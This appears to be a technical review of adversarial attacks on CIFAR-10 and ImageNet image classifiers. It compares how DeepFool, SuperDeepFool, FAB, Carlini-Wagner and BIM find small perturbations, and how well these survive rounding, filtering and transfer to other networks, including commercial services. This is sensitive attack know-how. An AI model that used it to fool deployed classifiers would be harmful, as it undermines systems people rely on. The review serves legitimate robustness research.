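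In L-infinity, Foolbox's BIM ranked third of all the attacks by average index, behind two versions of Auto-PGD. Carlini-Wagner did much worse. The cap on passes may partly explain this, because the original algorithm needs about 46 reductions to lower its threshold from 1 to 2/255, and 1,000 steps would allow only about 20 per reduction. But BIM was also slightly ahead in Carlini and Wagner's own easiest-target results, which had no such cap.

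The choice of library can reverse the ranking of the attacks. Torchattacks' Carlini-Wagner scores slightly below Foolbox's DeepFool in L2 on the undefended network. ART's BIM scores below every version of DeepFool, but Foolbox's BIM scores above Foolbox's DeepFool.

Cinà and colleagues traced some of these differences to the code. ART's Carlini-Wagner computes the gradients of two logits separately instead of the single gradient of their difference. This takes extra backward passes, so the attack reaches the cap after fewer steps. Torchattacks' DeepFool has no row in the table because it could crash on a batch of images by trying to read a class index that did not exist. ART's low BIM score remains unexplained.

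Success rates do not show most of this variation. On one of the adversarially trained networks, AdvLib's L-infinity Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on every image but had an index of 0.006. On the same network, ART's L2 version of BIM succeeded on 93.2% of images but had an index of 0.007. Almost all the misclassified images these attacks produced were so far from the originals that they barely affected the index.

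DeepFool's score also depends heavily on the network. Foolbox's L2 version scores 0.67 on the undefended network, 0.58 on the one with a certified defence, 0.50 and 0.27 on the two adversarially trained networks, and 0.01 on the one that obscures its gradients. DeepFool ties with Foolbox's Carlini-Wagner attack on the network with a certified defence, where both score 0.58. On the network with obscured gradients, Carlini-Wagner scores 0.67 and BIM 0.82, while DeepFool changes every label but needs much larger perturbations.

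## What DeepFool loses by halting at the first misclassification

DeepFool's perturbation can be longer than necessary for two reasons. The last step can carry the image past the decision boundary, so that a shorter perturbation in the same direction would also change the label. DeepFool's path can also cross the boundary at a point that is not the closest one to the original image. DeepFool corrects neither problem because it stops as soon as the label changes.

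The two losses multiply. Let L be the length of DeepFool's perturbation, B the length at which a perturbation in that direction first reaches the boundary, and d the distance to the nearest boundary point. Then

L / d = (L / B) × (B / d),

where L / B measures excess length and B / d measures direction error. If L is 20% longer than B and B is 50% longer than d, the perturbation is 80% too long.

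### Steps that land too far or too short

Whether a DeepFool step lands past the boundary depends on how the logit margin curves. Suppose the margin at distance t from the original image is f(t) = 1 − t − t², which falls faster as t grows. DeepFool follows the slope at the original image, which is −1, and steps to t = 1. The boundary is at t = 0.618, so the image has a new label and DeepFool halts 62% farther from the original than necessary. The overshoot factor then moves the image to t = 1.02.

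Newton's method, on which DeepFool is based, would turn back at this point:

| Newton step | t | f(t) | Distance beyond the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | −1.000 | 62% |
| 2 | 0.667 | −0.111 | 8% |
| 3 | 0.619 | −0.002 | 0.2% |

All three images are misclassified, so an attack that took two more steps could return the last one and lose almost nothing. Removing DeepFool's halting rule would not be enough, because its multiclass formula would take the next step forward to 1.333 instead of back to 0.667.

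A margin that levels off has the opposite effect, making DeepFool's steps fall short of the boundary. In the earlier overshoot example, f(t) = 1 − 2t + 0.5t², the boundary is at 0.586 and the steps reach 0.5 and then 0.583. The overshoot factor then moves the image to 0.595, only 1.6% too far.

DeepFool usually needs only two or three steps on CIFAR-10, so its last step can make up much of the perturbation. A fairly mild curve in the margin is then enough to make it overshoot noticeably. If DeepFool takes a single step and the margin's slope becomes a quarter steeper along the way, the image moves about 11% too far.

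A binary search along the line between the original image and DeepFool's final image can remove excess perturbation length with little compute. It needs only the predicted label at each trial point, so it uses forward passes and no gradients. Ten trials locate a crossing of the decision boundary to within 0.1% of the perturbation's length.

### The angle at the boundary

The shortest L2 perturbation meets a smooth boundary at a right angle, unless the limits on pixel values prevent it. At any other angle, part of the perturbation runs parallel to the boundary, and sliding the end point along the boundary would shorten it. The gradient of the logit difference is perpendicular to the boundary, so an experimenter can check the angle by comparing the perturbation's direction with that of the gradient at the end point.

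DeepFool's perturbation is a sum of steps, each following the gradient at a different image. In the pseudocode of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, the loop checks the label before computing any gradients. DeepFool therefore never computes the gradient at its final image, which is needed to detect a bad angle between that gradient and the total perturbation.

Let u and v be the changes to two pixel values, and let the margin be f = 1 − 5u − 50uv. At the original image, a small change to v has no effect on f, so DeepFool changes only u and reaches (0.2, 0). The margin there is exactly zero, so the perturbation crosses the boundary only by the overshoot. But at that point f falls fastest in the direction (1, 2), which is 63° away from the perturbation. The nearest boundary point is (0.114, 0.075), at a distance of 0.137, so DeepFool's perturbation is 46% too long even without the overshoot.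 Further steps of Newton's method could not shorten it, because f is already zero and each step would have length zero.

If the boundary is flat, the perturbation length needed in a given direction is the shortest distance to the boundary divided by the cosine of the angle between that direction and the perpendicular. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) derives this formula for attacks that use only the predicted label. In the two-pixel example the cosine is 0.447, so the formula gives a perturbation 2.2 times as long as necessary. The true factor is 1.46, because this boundary curves away from the original image.

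Meeting the boundary at a right angle doesn't prove that a perturbation is the shortest. In the earlier example with f = 1 − 5u − 25v², DeepFool also ends at (0.2, 0) and meets the boundary there at 90°, but a different boundary point is only 0.173 from the starting point.

### Measuring both losses on CIFAR-10

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested whether DeepFool's perturbations were longer than necessary. They attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on a ResNet-18, multiplied each perturbation by a series of factors below 1, and counted how many images the network still misclassified. A perturbation that ends on the decision boundary should fail as soon as it is shortened. Most of the perturbations kept working until the factor fell to about 0.9, which suggests that they were roughly 11% too long. DeepFool's usual overshoot past the boundary accounts for about 2 percentage points of this.

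They call halting "one potential reason" for the excess, since the first misclassified image may lie well inside the new class. The one-dimensional examples support that explanation, but the shrinking test alone can't establish it.

The SuperDeepFool paper also reports the cosine between each perturbation and the gradient at its end point, for both DeepFool and SuperDeepFool. A cosine of 1 means the two point in the same direction. The angles in brackets are converted from the reported cosines.

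| Attack | LeNet | ResNet-18 | WRN-28-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.89 (27°) | 0.14 (82°) | 0.21 (78°) |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.92 (23°) | 0.72 (44°) | 0.80 (37°) |

DeepFool's direction is nearly as good as SuperDeepFool's on LeNet but much worse on the two deeper networks. A cosine of 0.14 is still far better than chance, because with 3,072 pixel values a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given gradient.

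The cosines probably exaggerate how much longer than necessary DeepFool's perturbations are. If the boundary of WRN-28-10 were flat, a cosine of 0.21 would make them 4.8 times as long as necessary, but they are only two to three times as long as SuperDeepFool's. A curved boundary would explain part of this discrepancy, as in the two-pixel example. The end point may also lie past the boundary, where the gradient can differ from the gradient on the boundary. In a separate test on the ResNet-18, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues shrank each perturbation until it ended on the boundary before measuring the angle, and DeepFool's cosines still did not cluster near 1.

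### SuperDeepFool's projection step

SuperDeepFool uses the gradient that DeepFool leaves out. For an original image x₀, the version that worked best repeats these steps:

1. Run DeepFool from the current image until the label changes, and call the result x̃.
2. At x̃, compute w, the gradient of the new class's logit minus the gradient of the original class's logit.
3. Keep only the part of the perturbation that lies along w, which gives the image x = x₀ + ((x̃ − x₀)·w / ‖w‖²) w.
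4. Stop if x is still misclassified. Otherwise return to the first instruction, starting from x.

If x̃ is on the boundary and the boundary is flat, the third instruction gives the boundary point nearest to the original image. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues justify this step with earlier findings that decision boundaries have little average curvature near data. Mickisch and colleagues describe findings that boundaries are flat in most directions and curved in only a few. DeepFool benefits less from a flat boundary because it computes gradients at images that haven't reached the boundary yet, and these gradients may point in a different direction from those at the boundary.

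On the example with f = 1 − 5u − 50uv, ignoring the overshoot, SuperDeepFool needs two rounds:

| Stage | Image change (u, v) | f | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool, round 1 | (0.200, 0) | 0 | 0.200 |
| Projection, round 1 | (0.040, 0.080) | 0.64 | 0.089 |
| DeepFool, round 2 | (0.108, 0.095) | −0.05 | 0.144 |
| Projection, round 2 | (0.123, 0.068) | −0.03 | 0.140 |

The first projection shortens the perturbation too much and returns the image to its original class. This still helps, because DeepFool's next run starts from an image where both u and v affect f. The final distance is within 3% of the true minimum of 0.137, while the distance from DeepFool alone is 46% above it.

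Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared several schedules on a small CIFAR-10 network with the same design that Carlini and Wagner had used:

| DeepFool steps per round | Projections per round | Median L2 distance | Gradients per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until the label changes | None (ordinary DeepFool) | 0.15 | 14 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.13 | 22 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.14 | 26 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.11 | 30 |
| Until the label changes | 1 | 0.10 | 32 |

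The best schedule reduces the median perturbation size by a third and uses 18 extra gradient computations. Three projections in a row do slightly worse than one. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues suspect that repeated projections undo DeepFool's progress towards the boundary. They also prove that projections alone either make the perturbation parallel to the gradient or shrink it to zero, so the attack needs DeepFool's steps to keep the image misclassified.

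The one-third reduction may not hold for other copies of this network. On earlier copies, the best attacks reached medians of about 0.13, only slightly below DeepFool's usual result.

SuperDeepFool also has a halting rule, but it stops only when a projection produces a misclassified image, so it always corrects the direction at least once before halting.

### Which loss is larger

The excess length in the shrinking test was about a tenth, too little to explain why DeepFool's perturbations on WRN-28-10 are two to three times as long as those of better attacks. This suggests that the direction of the perturbation matters more than its excess length, but the two figures come from different networks, since the shrinking test used a ResNet-18.

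An appendix to the SuperDeepFool paper provides a better comparison. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues added a line search to the end of DeepFool and SuperDeepFool, then ran both attacks on a normally trained WRN-28-10 and on three networks trained for robustness, labelled R1, R2 and R3. The line search removes excess length from the perturbation without changing its direction, so the remaining difference between the two attacks is an estimate of direction error.

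| Network | DeepFool | DeepFool with line search | SuperDeepFool with line search | Excess length | Direction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 19% | 78% |
| R1 | 1.02 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 17% | 19% |
| R2 | 1.73 | 1.40 | 0.91 | 24% | 54% |
| R3 | 1.36 | 1.13 | 1.04 | 20% | 9% |

The percentages in the last two columns are ratios of the rounded distances, not averages over individual images. For WRN-28-10, rounding alone means the direction error could be anywhere from about 63% to 94%. The estimates are also more likely to be too low than too high, because SuperDeepFool's own perturbations may be longer than the true minimum.

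Excess length is similar on all four networks, at 17 to 24%, and larger than the shrinking test suggested. Direction error varies much more. It is clearly the larger loss on WRN-28-10 and R2, about equal to excess length on R1, and smaller on R3. So direction error accounts for most of DeepFool's poor result on the normally trained network.

Curvature may account for part of this variation. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured how quickly the input gradient changes relative to its own length. The average was 74 per unit of L2 distance on a normally trained network and 4.3 on a network trained with DDN examples, which appears to be R1. Multiplying these rates by DeepFool's distances of 0.19 and 1.02 gives 14 and 4.4. The gradient can therefore change more on the way to the normally trained network's boundary, even though it is much closer. R2's large direction error remains unexplained.

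Other attacks gain little from the extra line search. On WRN-28-10, it reduced DDN's distance from 0.13 to 0.12 and left ALMA's at 0.10. DDN and ALMA keep adjusting the perturbation after the label changes, so they usually finish close to the boundary without a line search. The search reduced SuperDeepFool's distances by only 2 to 5% on the robust networks.

The line search would also improve studies that use DeepFool to measure distance to the boundary, such as Mickisch and colleagues' study. With a few forward passes per image, it would have removed the excess length from their estimates, but not the error in direction.

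### Continuing after the first success

The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) keeps DeepFool's linear estimates but doesn't stop when the label changes. Croce and Hein, who introduced FAB in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, argue that DeepFool does nothing to keep its result near the original image, because each step minimizes only the distance from the current image to the boundary.

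At each iteration, FAB estimates the nearest class boundary as DeepFool does and then computes two steps to it: δ from the current image x, and δ₀ from the original image x₀. Unlike DeepFool's steps, both take the limits on pixel values into account. FAB combines the two:

x′ = (1 − α)(x + ηδ) + α(x₀ + ηδ₀).

The weight α pulls the new image towards the original. It equals ‖δ‖ / (‖δ‖ + ‖δ₀‖), capped at 0.1 in the CIFAR-10 experiments. The pull is therefore weaker when the current image is close to the estimated boundary. The factor η is 1.05 and serves the same purpose as DeepFool's overshoot.

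If x′ is misclassified, FAB saves it if it is the closest misclassified point to the original image so far. Either way, FAB then moves x′ 10% of the way back to the original image and continues from there. After the last iteration, a short search along the line from the saved point to the original image removes most of the perturbation's remaining excess length.

Both earlier examples show the benefit of continuing after the first misclassification. With f(t) = 1 − t − t², FAB's first three images are all misclassified, at t = 1.050, 0.645 and 0.622. The third is less than 1% beyond the boundary, while DeepFool halts after its first step and returns 1.02. With f = 1 − 5u − 50uv, FAB's first four images are all misclassified, at distances of 0.210, 0.184, 0.164 and 0.152 from the original. Each is in a better direction than the one before, although the last is still 11% farther from the original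 than the nearest boundary point.

Croce and Hein attacked three versions of a ten-layer network on CIFAR-10. The table gives the mean distance over images that the network classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it.

| Training | Distance | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | L2 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Robust in L-infinity | L2 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
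| Robust in L2 | L2 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Normal | L-infinity | 0.008 | – | 0.006 |
| Robust in L-infinity | L-infinity | 0.032 | – | 0.024 |
| Robust in L2 | L-infinity | 0.026 | – | 0.019 |

DeepFool's perturbations are 30 to 37% longer than FAB's in all six comparisons. The gap is much larger on WRN-28-10, where Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report medians of 0.26 for DeepFool and 0.11 for FAB.

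Croce and Hein also tested FAB's parts separately on an MNIST network trained for robustness. Adding only the pull towards the original image improved on DeepFool. Removing the pull but keeping the move back after each success made the attack worse. Getting the best result therefore requires steps that take the original image into account, in addition to continuing after the first misclassification.

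FAB takes more computation than DeepFool. Each iteration takes two forward passes and one backward pass, and Croce and Hein ran 100 iterations from each starting point. With ten starting points, attacking 1,000 CIFAR-10 images took 1,209 seconds, about a third of the 3,691 seconds that Carlini-Wagner needed.

Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019), in *Walking on the Edge*, propose another way to use the steps after a success. Their boundary projection attack first tries to cross the boundary quickly, not necessarily near the closest point. Its steps start small to limit the perturbation, then grow until the label changes. The attack then moves along the boundary towards the original image. While the image is misclassified, the attack moves towards the same point as SuperDeepFool's projection but stops once the perturbation has shrunk to a chosen fraction of its size. With a fraction of 0.9,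 the attack would move the two-pixel image from (0.2, 0) to (0.180, 0.010), where f is 0.01. SuperDeepFool's first projection takes the same image to a point where f is 0.64. Smaller moves keep the linear estimate more accurate, but the attack needs more of them.

Running an attack for longer eventually brings little improvement. When Scionis and colleagues divided a fixed number of passes among several minimum-norm attacks, their selection procedure gave some attacks only 100 to 200 of a possible 1,000 passes, because further steps rarely found a smaller perturbation.

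## Confidence, rounding and transfer to other models

A small perturbation gives a good estimate of the distance to the decision boundary, but an adversarial example just past the boundary is easy to undo. Saving the image as a file, compressing it, smoothing it or classifying it with another network can return it to the correct class. Moving the example further into the wrong class usually makes it more robust to these changes, but requires a larger perturbation.

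On the two-pixel classifier, BIM ended at f = −0.40, DeepFool at −0.02 and Carlini-Wagner at −0.007. Suppose a second classifier has the same weights but a constant of −2.4 instead of −2.5, which raises f by 0.1 everywhere. BIM's image stays in class B, at f = −0.30. The DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner images, which have smaller perturbations than BIM's, return to class A.

### Confidence in the wrong class

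The confidence parameter κ sets how far the wrong class must lead in logits, so it also limits that class's probability. With ten classes and a lead of exactly κ over the runner-up, the probability lies between 1/(1 + 9e^−κ) and 1/(1 + e^−κ). The range is 10 to 50% for κ = 0, 23 to 73% for κ = 1 and 94 to 99% for κ = 5. BIM has no such setting, so its confidence depends on how much of its budget is left after the image crosses the decision boundary.

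In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi measured a DenseNet's confidence on each attack's CIFAR-10 examples. The model gave the wrong class an average probability of 95% for BIM, 98% for Carlini-Wagner in L2 and 73% for DeepFool. Its average confidence on unmodified test images was 92%.

At κ = 0, the Carlini-Wagner attack can't produce a probability much above 50%, so its 98% figure does not describe that setting. Xu and his co-authors had adjusted the attacks to give confident errors, and 98% corresponds to a lead of roughly 4 to 6 logits. DeepFool's 73% is also too high for images that lie just over the boundary. Xu's team may have raised its overshoot factor, or its last steps may have landed well past the boundary.

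### Rounding to 256 levels

An attack computes pixel values as real numbers, but an ordinary image file stores each value as one of 256 levels. Carlini and Wagner solve the continuous problem first and then round each value to the nearest level. If rounding undoes the misclassification, as it sometimes does, they search greedily among images that use only these levels, changing one pixel value at a time until the attack works again. This repair never failed in their experiments, and all their reported success rates include rounding.

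Rounding can undo a misclassification, as it does for the last image that DDN found on the two-pixel classifier. That image is 0.2004 from the original, with f = −0.002. In brightness levels, its values are 96.8 and 86.6. Rounding them to 97 and 87 raises f to 0.006 and returns the image to class A. Lowering the first value to 96 brings f down to −0.006 and restores the misclassification, at a distance of 0.201. DeepFool's image has a little more margin because of its overshoot, and it stays in class B after rounding.

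On CIFAR-10, rounding errors are large compared with the smallest perturbations. Rounding moves each value by up to half a level, or 1/510. If the errors are spread evenly over that range, their total L2 length across 3,072 values is about 0.063, more than a third of the 0.17 that Carlini and Wagner reported for the easiest target. Most of this error is in directions that hardly affect the logits, so it disrupts the attack less than its length suggests. But an example made with κ = 0 has almost no margin, so even a small change in the logits can undo the misclassification.

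Carlini and Wagner note that rounding rarely matters for FGSM with a budget of 0.1, which is about 25 levels. It doesn't matter for BIM when the budget and step size are whole numbers of levels, as in the original settings, because every image BIM produces from a stored image is then already valid.

### Filtering and compression

Filters change an image more than rounding does. In *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) tested the attack at its default confidence setting on a small CIFAR-10 network. They applied a median filter, which replaces each pixel value with the median of a 2 by 2 window. The untargeted L2 attack reduced accuracy to zero, and the filter restored it to 68.2%. Accuracy on filtered images without any attack was 73.0%, so the perturbation accounted for less than five percentage points of the remaining loss.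 Xu and his co-authors attribute the filter's effectiveness partly to the small size of the perturbations.

*Feature Squeezing* tests all three attacks in the more confident versions described above. The table gives the percentage of 100 attacked images that the DenseNet still misclassified after each kind of processing. A colour depth of 5 bits leaves 32 levels per value, and 4 bits leaves 16. Non-local means replaces each patch of the image with an average of similar patches nearby. The Carlini-Wagner rows are for attacks aimed at the next class in CIFAR-10's numbering.

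| Attack | Confidence | No processing | 5 bits | 4 bits | Non-local means | Median filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85% | 85 | 83 | 79 | 73 | 62 |
| BIM | 95% | 92 | 87 | 71 | 54 | 44 |
| Carlini-Wagner, L-infinity | 98% | 100 | 88 | 31 | 20 | 16 |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 98% | 100 | 60 | 16 | 16 | 13 |
| DeepFool | 73% | 98 | 60 | 28 | 24 | 17 |

About half of BIM's successful examples survived the median filter, compared with about one in six of DeepFool's. The filter causes some of the remaining misclassifications, since it lowered the network's accuracy on unmodified test images from 94.8% to 89.3%. With 100 images per attack, the difference between DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner is too small to support a conclusion.

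Confidence did not reliably predict which attacks' examples would survive. The Carlini-Wagner examples had the highest confidence but did no better than DeepFool's under the median filter, while FGSM's lasted longest with a confidence of only 85%. Perturbation size doesn't fully explain survival either. The L-infinity version of Carlini-Wagner made larger changes than BIM by both distance measures, yet far fewer of its examples survived.

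The choice of target may explain the gap between BIM and Carlini-Wagner. Suppose the true class leads its nearest rival by 4 logits and a chosen target by 8. An untargeted attack toward the rival and a targeted attack each finish with the wrong class ahead by 4. If the logits change in proportion to the perturbation and a filter halves each perturbation, the untargeted example ends at a tie, while the targeted one ends with the true class ahead by 2. BIM was untargeted in this experiment, so it could cross the nearest boundary and use the rest of its perturbation budget to move further past it.

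High confidence can even make an example easier to detect. The detector in *Feature Squeezing* compares the network's probabilities before and after filtering, adds up the absolute differences and raises an alarm if the total exceeds 1.14. If the network assigns an example 50% frog and 50% truck, and filtering changes this to 92% and 8%, the total is 0.84 and the detector misses it. If the network had assigned 98% to truck before filtering, the total would be 1.80. The detector caught every successful example from the L2 version of Carlini-Wagner, 77% of DeepFool's and 55% of BIM's.

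None of the attacks took the filters into account. An attacker who knows about a filter can include it when computing the perturbation, so these percentages measure how well existing adversarial examples survive filtering and are only weak evidence of how well the filters work as defences.

There is less evidence on compression. Xu et al. report that Kurakin et al. found that JPEG compression at a quality of 10 out of 100 undid at most 30% of successful FGSM examples with a budget of 16/255. That budget is twice the usual CIFAR-10 limit, so the result can't be applied to the much smaller perturbations from DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner.

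### Transfer between CIFAR-10 networks

An adversarial example transfers if it also fools a network that the attacker didn't use to make it. Transfer matters to an attacker who can't obtain the target network's gradients and has to attack a substitute.

Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020), in *TREND*, measured transfer between CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights. They used only images that both networks classified correctly. The transfer rate is the share of examples fooling the first network that also fooled the second. PGD, which is BIM with a random start, ran for 40 steps with a budget of 8/255. The table gives the results for ResNet-18 networks trained with either stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or Adam.

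| Attack | Transfer, SGD | L2 distance, SGD | Transfer, Adam | L2 distance, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 89.9% | 1.41 | 98.2% | 1.43 |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | 3.9% | 0.18 | 3.1% | 0.14 |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 30 | 82.9% | 0.99 | 25.1% | 0.27 |
| DeepFool | 5.5% | 0.41 | 3.7% | 0.28 |

PGD's examples transfer far more often, but its perturbations are 3.4 times as long as DeepFool's on the SGD-trained networks and about eight times as long as Carlini-Wagner's at κ = 0. Ravikumar and colleagues attribute the low transfer rates of DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner to their low confidence, since the perturbations suit one network and another network's boundary is in a slightly different place.

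They also tested two versions of VGG-11, an older convolutional design, which makes six combinations of architecture and optimiser. In all six, DeepFool transferred slightly more often than Carlini-Wagner at κ = 0, with rates of 1.5 to 15.8% compared with 1.4 to 6.3%. DeepFool's perturbations are longer, which makes them less efficient but helps them transfer slightly more often.

The reported perturbation sizes suggest that this attack was the L-infinity version of DeepFool. On the SGD-trained ResNet-18s, its L2 distance was 0.413 and its L-infinity distance was 0.008. The ratio of the two is about 52, close to the maximum of 55.4 for CIFAR-10 images.

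### What κ buys

On the SGD-trained ResNet-18s, raising Carlini-Wagner's confidence parameter κ from 0 to 30 increased the transfer rate from 3.9% to 82.9%. It also multiplied the L2 distance by 5.6 and raised the largest change to a pixel value from 0.019 to 0.086, or about 22 brightness levels. On one of the VGG-11 versions, Carlini-Wagner with κ = 30 transferred 95.1% of the time and PGD 58.6%, so BIM-style attacks don't always transfer best. PGD's perturbation was larger in L2 on that model, but its largest change to a pixel value was only a quarter of Carlini-Wagner's.

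The same κ can require very different increases in perturbation size on two networks. With Adam-trained ResNet-18s, κ = 30 added only 0.12 to the L2 distance, and the transfer rate reached just 25.1%. The logits of these networks evidently change much faster with distance, by about 240 per unit of L2 compared with 37 for the SGD-trained networks. Scaling up a network's logits makes any given κ easier to reach.

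Examples made on SGD-trained networks with κ = 30 transferred to Adam-trained ones 88.3% of the time, so the Adam-trained networks are not simply harder to fool. Only 14.9% transferred in the other direction, because the examples made on Adam-trained networks lie much closer to their originals.

Carlini and Wagner tested how κ affects transfer on MNIST, using two networks trained on separate halves of the training data. The transfer rate rose roughly linearly as κ went from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%. Transfer from an ordinary network to a defensively distilled one required κ = 40 to reach the same rate. Carlini and Wagner recommend testing any defence with transferred high-confidence examples, since this works even if the defence hides its gradients.

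Setting κ very high can reduce transfer. *An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes an MNIST experiment in which transfer to a distilled network fell again once κ exceeded 50. Above that value, the attacks often could not find a sufficiently confident example even on the network they were attacking.

Raising κ helped transfer less in studies of larger images. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, which compares ImageNet networks, it improved Carlini-Wagner's transfer only slightly and lowered its success rate on the attacked network. BIM transferred much better, especially with larger budgets and often with fewer steps. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) sent 36,000 adversarial examples per task to four commercial image-recognition services, using attacks that included PGD, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool.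 A large κ often made no difference. The gap between the two highest probabilities on the substitute network predicted transfer better than the gap in logits, and the perturbation's L2 size predicted it much better than its L-infinity size.

Single-step attacks did better than iterative ones in Mao and colleagues' study, which is consistent with how well FGSM held up under filtering. Extra steps probably adapt a perturbation to details of one network that other networks don't share. Neither study used CIFAR-10, and Mao and colleagues warn that commercial services may not return meaningful results for images that small.

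### Recent transfer studies

Recent transfer research on CIFAR-10 still uses BIM's basic method, usually with momentum. The momentum version, MI-FGSM, adds a decaying sum of earlier gradients to each new one and takes the sign of the result. It is the CIFAR-10 baseline in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks by an Input Transpose* (2025), and every attack compared in *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) builds on it.

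Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran the largest of these comparisons, with nine attacks and 181 CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. BIM, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool were not among the nine, so the study can't rank them, but it does show how much a transfer rate depends on the substitute, the network used to make the attack. Against undefended CIFAR-10 networks, attacks made on undefended substitutes reduced accuracy by 49 percentage points more, on average, than attacks made on the best defended substitute. Against defended networks, attacks made on even the worst defended substitute reduced accuracy by 4.6 points more than those made on undefended ones. A low transfer rate may therefore reflect a poor match between networks as well as a weak attack.

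### Perturbations of equal size

PGD's higher transfer rate in *TREND* could come from longer perturbations or from better directions. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, ran an ImageNet experiment that helps separate these explanations. They attacked a ResNet-50 with BIM at a budget of 0.02, Carlini-Wagner with κ = 5 and DeepFool with its usual overshoot of 0.02. They then kept only the sign of each change and set its size to 0.02, so all three perturbations had the same length in both L2 and L-infinity. The table gives the networks' accuracy on 200 images.

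| Tested on | No attack | Random signs | BIM | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attacked ResNet-50 | 83.0% | 82.0% | 0.0% | 7.0% | 4.5% |
| Average of three other networks | 81.3% | 82.0% | 63.3% | 77.0% | 68.3% |

On the three other networks, BIM lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, DeepFool by 13 and Carlini-Wagner by 4. DeepFool's directions therefore transfer fairly well once its perturbations are as large as BIM's. Random changes of the same size had no effect, so the drops in accuracy don't come from added noise alone.

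Equal rescaling removes differences in total size and in how far each attack went past the boundary. The comparison still isn't neutral, because rescaling also discards the relative sizes of the changes. If Carlini-Wagner changes one value by 0.05 and another by 0.0001, both become 0.02. BIM loses much less of this information, since it already takes sign steps and tends to finish with many values at the edge of its budget. BIM also optimised its perturbation for exactly this budget over 50 steps.

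The rescaling probably enlarged the DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner perturbations greatly. On a 224 by 224 colour image, changing every value by 0.02 gives an L2 distance of 7.8. *Feature Squeezing* reports ImageNet distances of about 0.7 for both attacks, on another network. The experiment therefore tests whether an attack's direction still works at perhaps ten times its original length, rather than testing the examples the attacks returned. After the rescaling, κ = 5 no longer guarantees any particular confidence.

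Using more source networks mattered more than the choice of attack. When Menn and colleagues averaged perturbations from 270 networks, with ten noisy copies of each image per network, accuracy on the same three test networks fell to 13.2% for BIM, 15.2% for DeepFool and 19.7% for Carlini-Wagner. They argue that every perturbation contains some features a person could recognise, such as the outline of a shark, and that averaging removes the noise specific to each network.

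The CIFAR-10 experiment measured how recognisable the perturbations were and did not report attack strength at equal size. It used a budget of 0.03 for BIM and κ = 0 for Carlini-Wagner. Four test networks received the scaled perturbations without the original images and were scored on how often they predicted the original class. Their accuracy was 9 or 10% on perturbations from a single network, no better than guessing. On perturbations averaged over 66 networks, it was 63% for BIM, 46% for Carlini-Wagner and 21% for DeepFool.

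DeepFool's lower figure is hard to interpret because Menn and his co-authors used stronger noise for DeepFool and averaged only 20 noisy copies per network, compared with 100 for BIM and Carlini-Wagner. The paper also gives Carlini-Wagner's weight c as 0 on CIFAR-10, which must be a misprint, because the attack would then leave the image unchanged.

### Whether DeepFool is weak

A simple filter defeated most of DeepFool's CIFAR-10 examples, and at most about one in six fooled a second network of the same design. By these measures, DeepFool is a weak attack. Carlini-Wagner at κ = 0 has the same weakness, although it is often considered one of the strongest attacks.

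Much of this weakness comes from where DeepFool stops. *Increased-confidence adversarial examples for deep learning counter-forensics* (2020) describes tests of several attacks on networks that detect image manipulation, with the attacks stopping at a chosen confidence instead of at the first label change. Higher confidence generally improved transfer and lowered image quality, though it improved transfer little when the gradient had almost vanished. MI-FGSM transferred no better than BIM when both stopped at the first label change, but it transferred better when it had to reach a higher confidence.

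A user could make DeepFool's examples more robust by raising the overshoot factor, η. On the two-pixel classifier, η = 1 doubles the perturbation to 0.4 and lowers f to −1, the same result as Carlini-Wagner with κ = 1. In a real network the two would differ, because Carlini-Wagner can choose a new direction for the more confident example, while DeepFool only moves further in the original direction. Ravikumar and colleagues advise against raising DeepFool's confidence because it defeats the attack's purpose of finding a small perturbation.

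DeepFool is a reasonable first choice for finding a nearby error because it needs few gradients. Its long perturbations on WRN-28-10 come from a fault in its search and are unrelated to the poor durability of its examples. An example that does not fool a second network still gives an upper bound on the distance to the first network's decision boundary.

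## How the choice of attack changes measured robustness

A weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. The best-known example is defensive distillation, a training method that once seemed to stop nearly every attack.

### Defensive distillation

According to Carlini and Wagner, early tests of defensive distillation cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The method has four steps:

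1. Train a network with all its logits divided by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax.
2. Run that network on the training images, still at temperature T, and record the ten probabilities it gives each image.
3. Train a second network of the same design at temperature T, using those probabilities as labels.
4. Use the second network with T set to 1.

The last step, setting T to 1, hides the gradients. During training, the second network had to produce confident probabilities from logits divided by T, so it learned logits about T times larger than usual. Once T is 1, those logits enter the softmax at full size and its gradients vanish, as they do on any very confident network. Carlini and Wagner used T = 100, the value that had worked best in the original tests.

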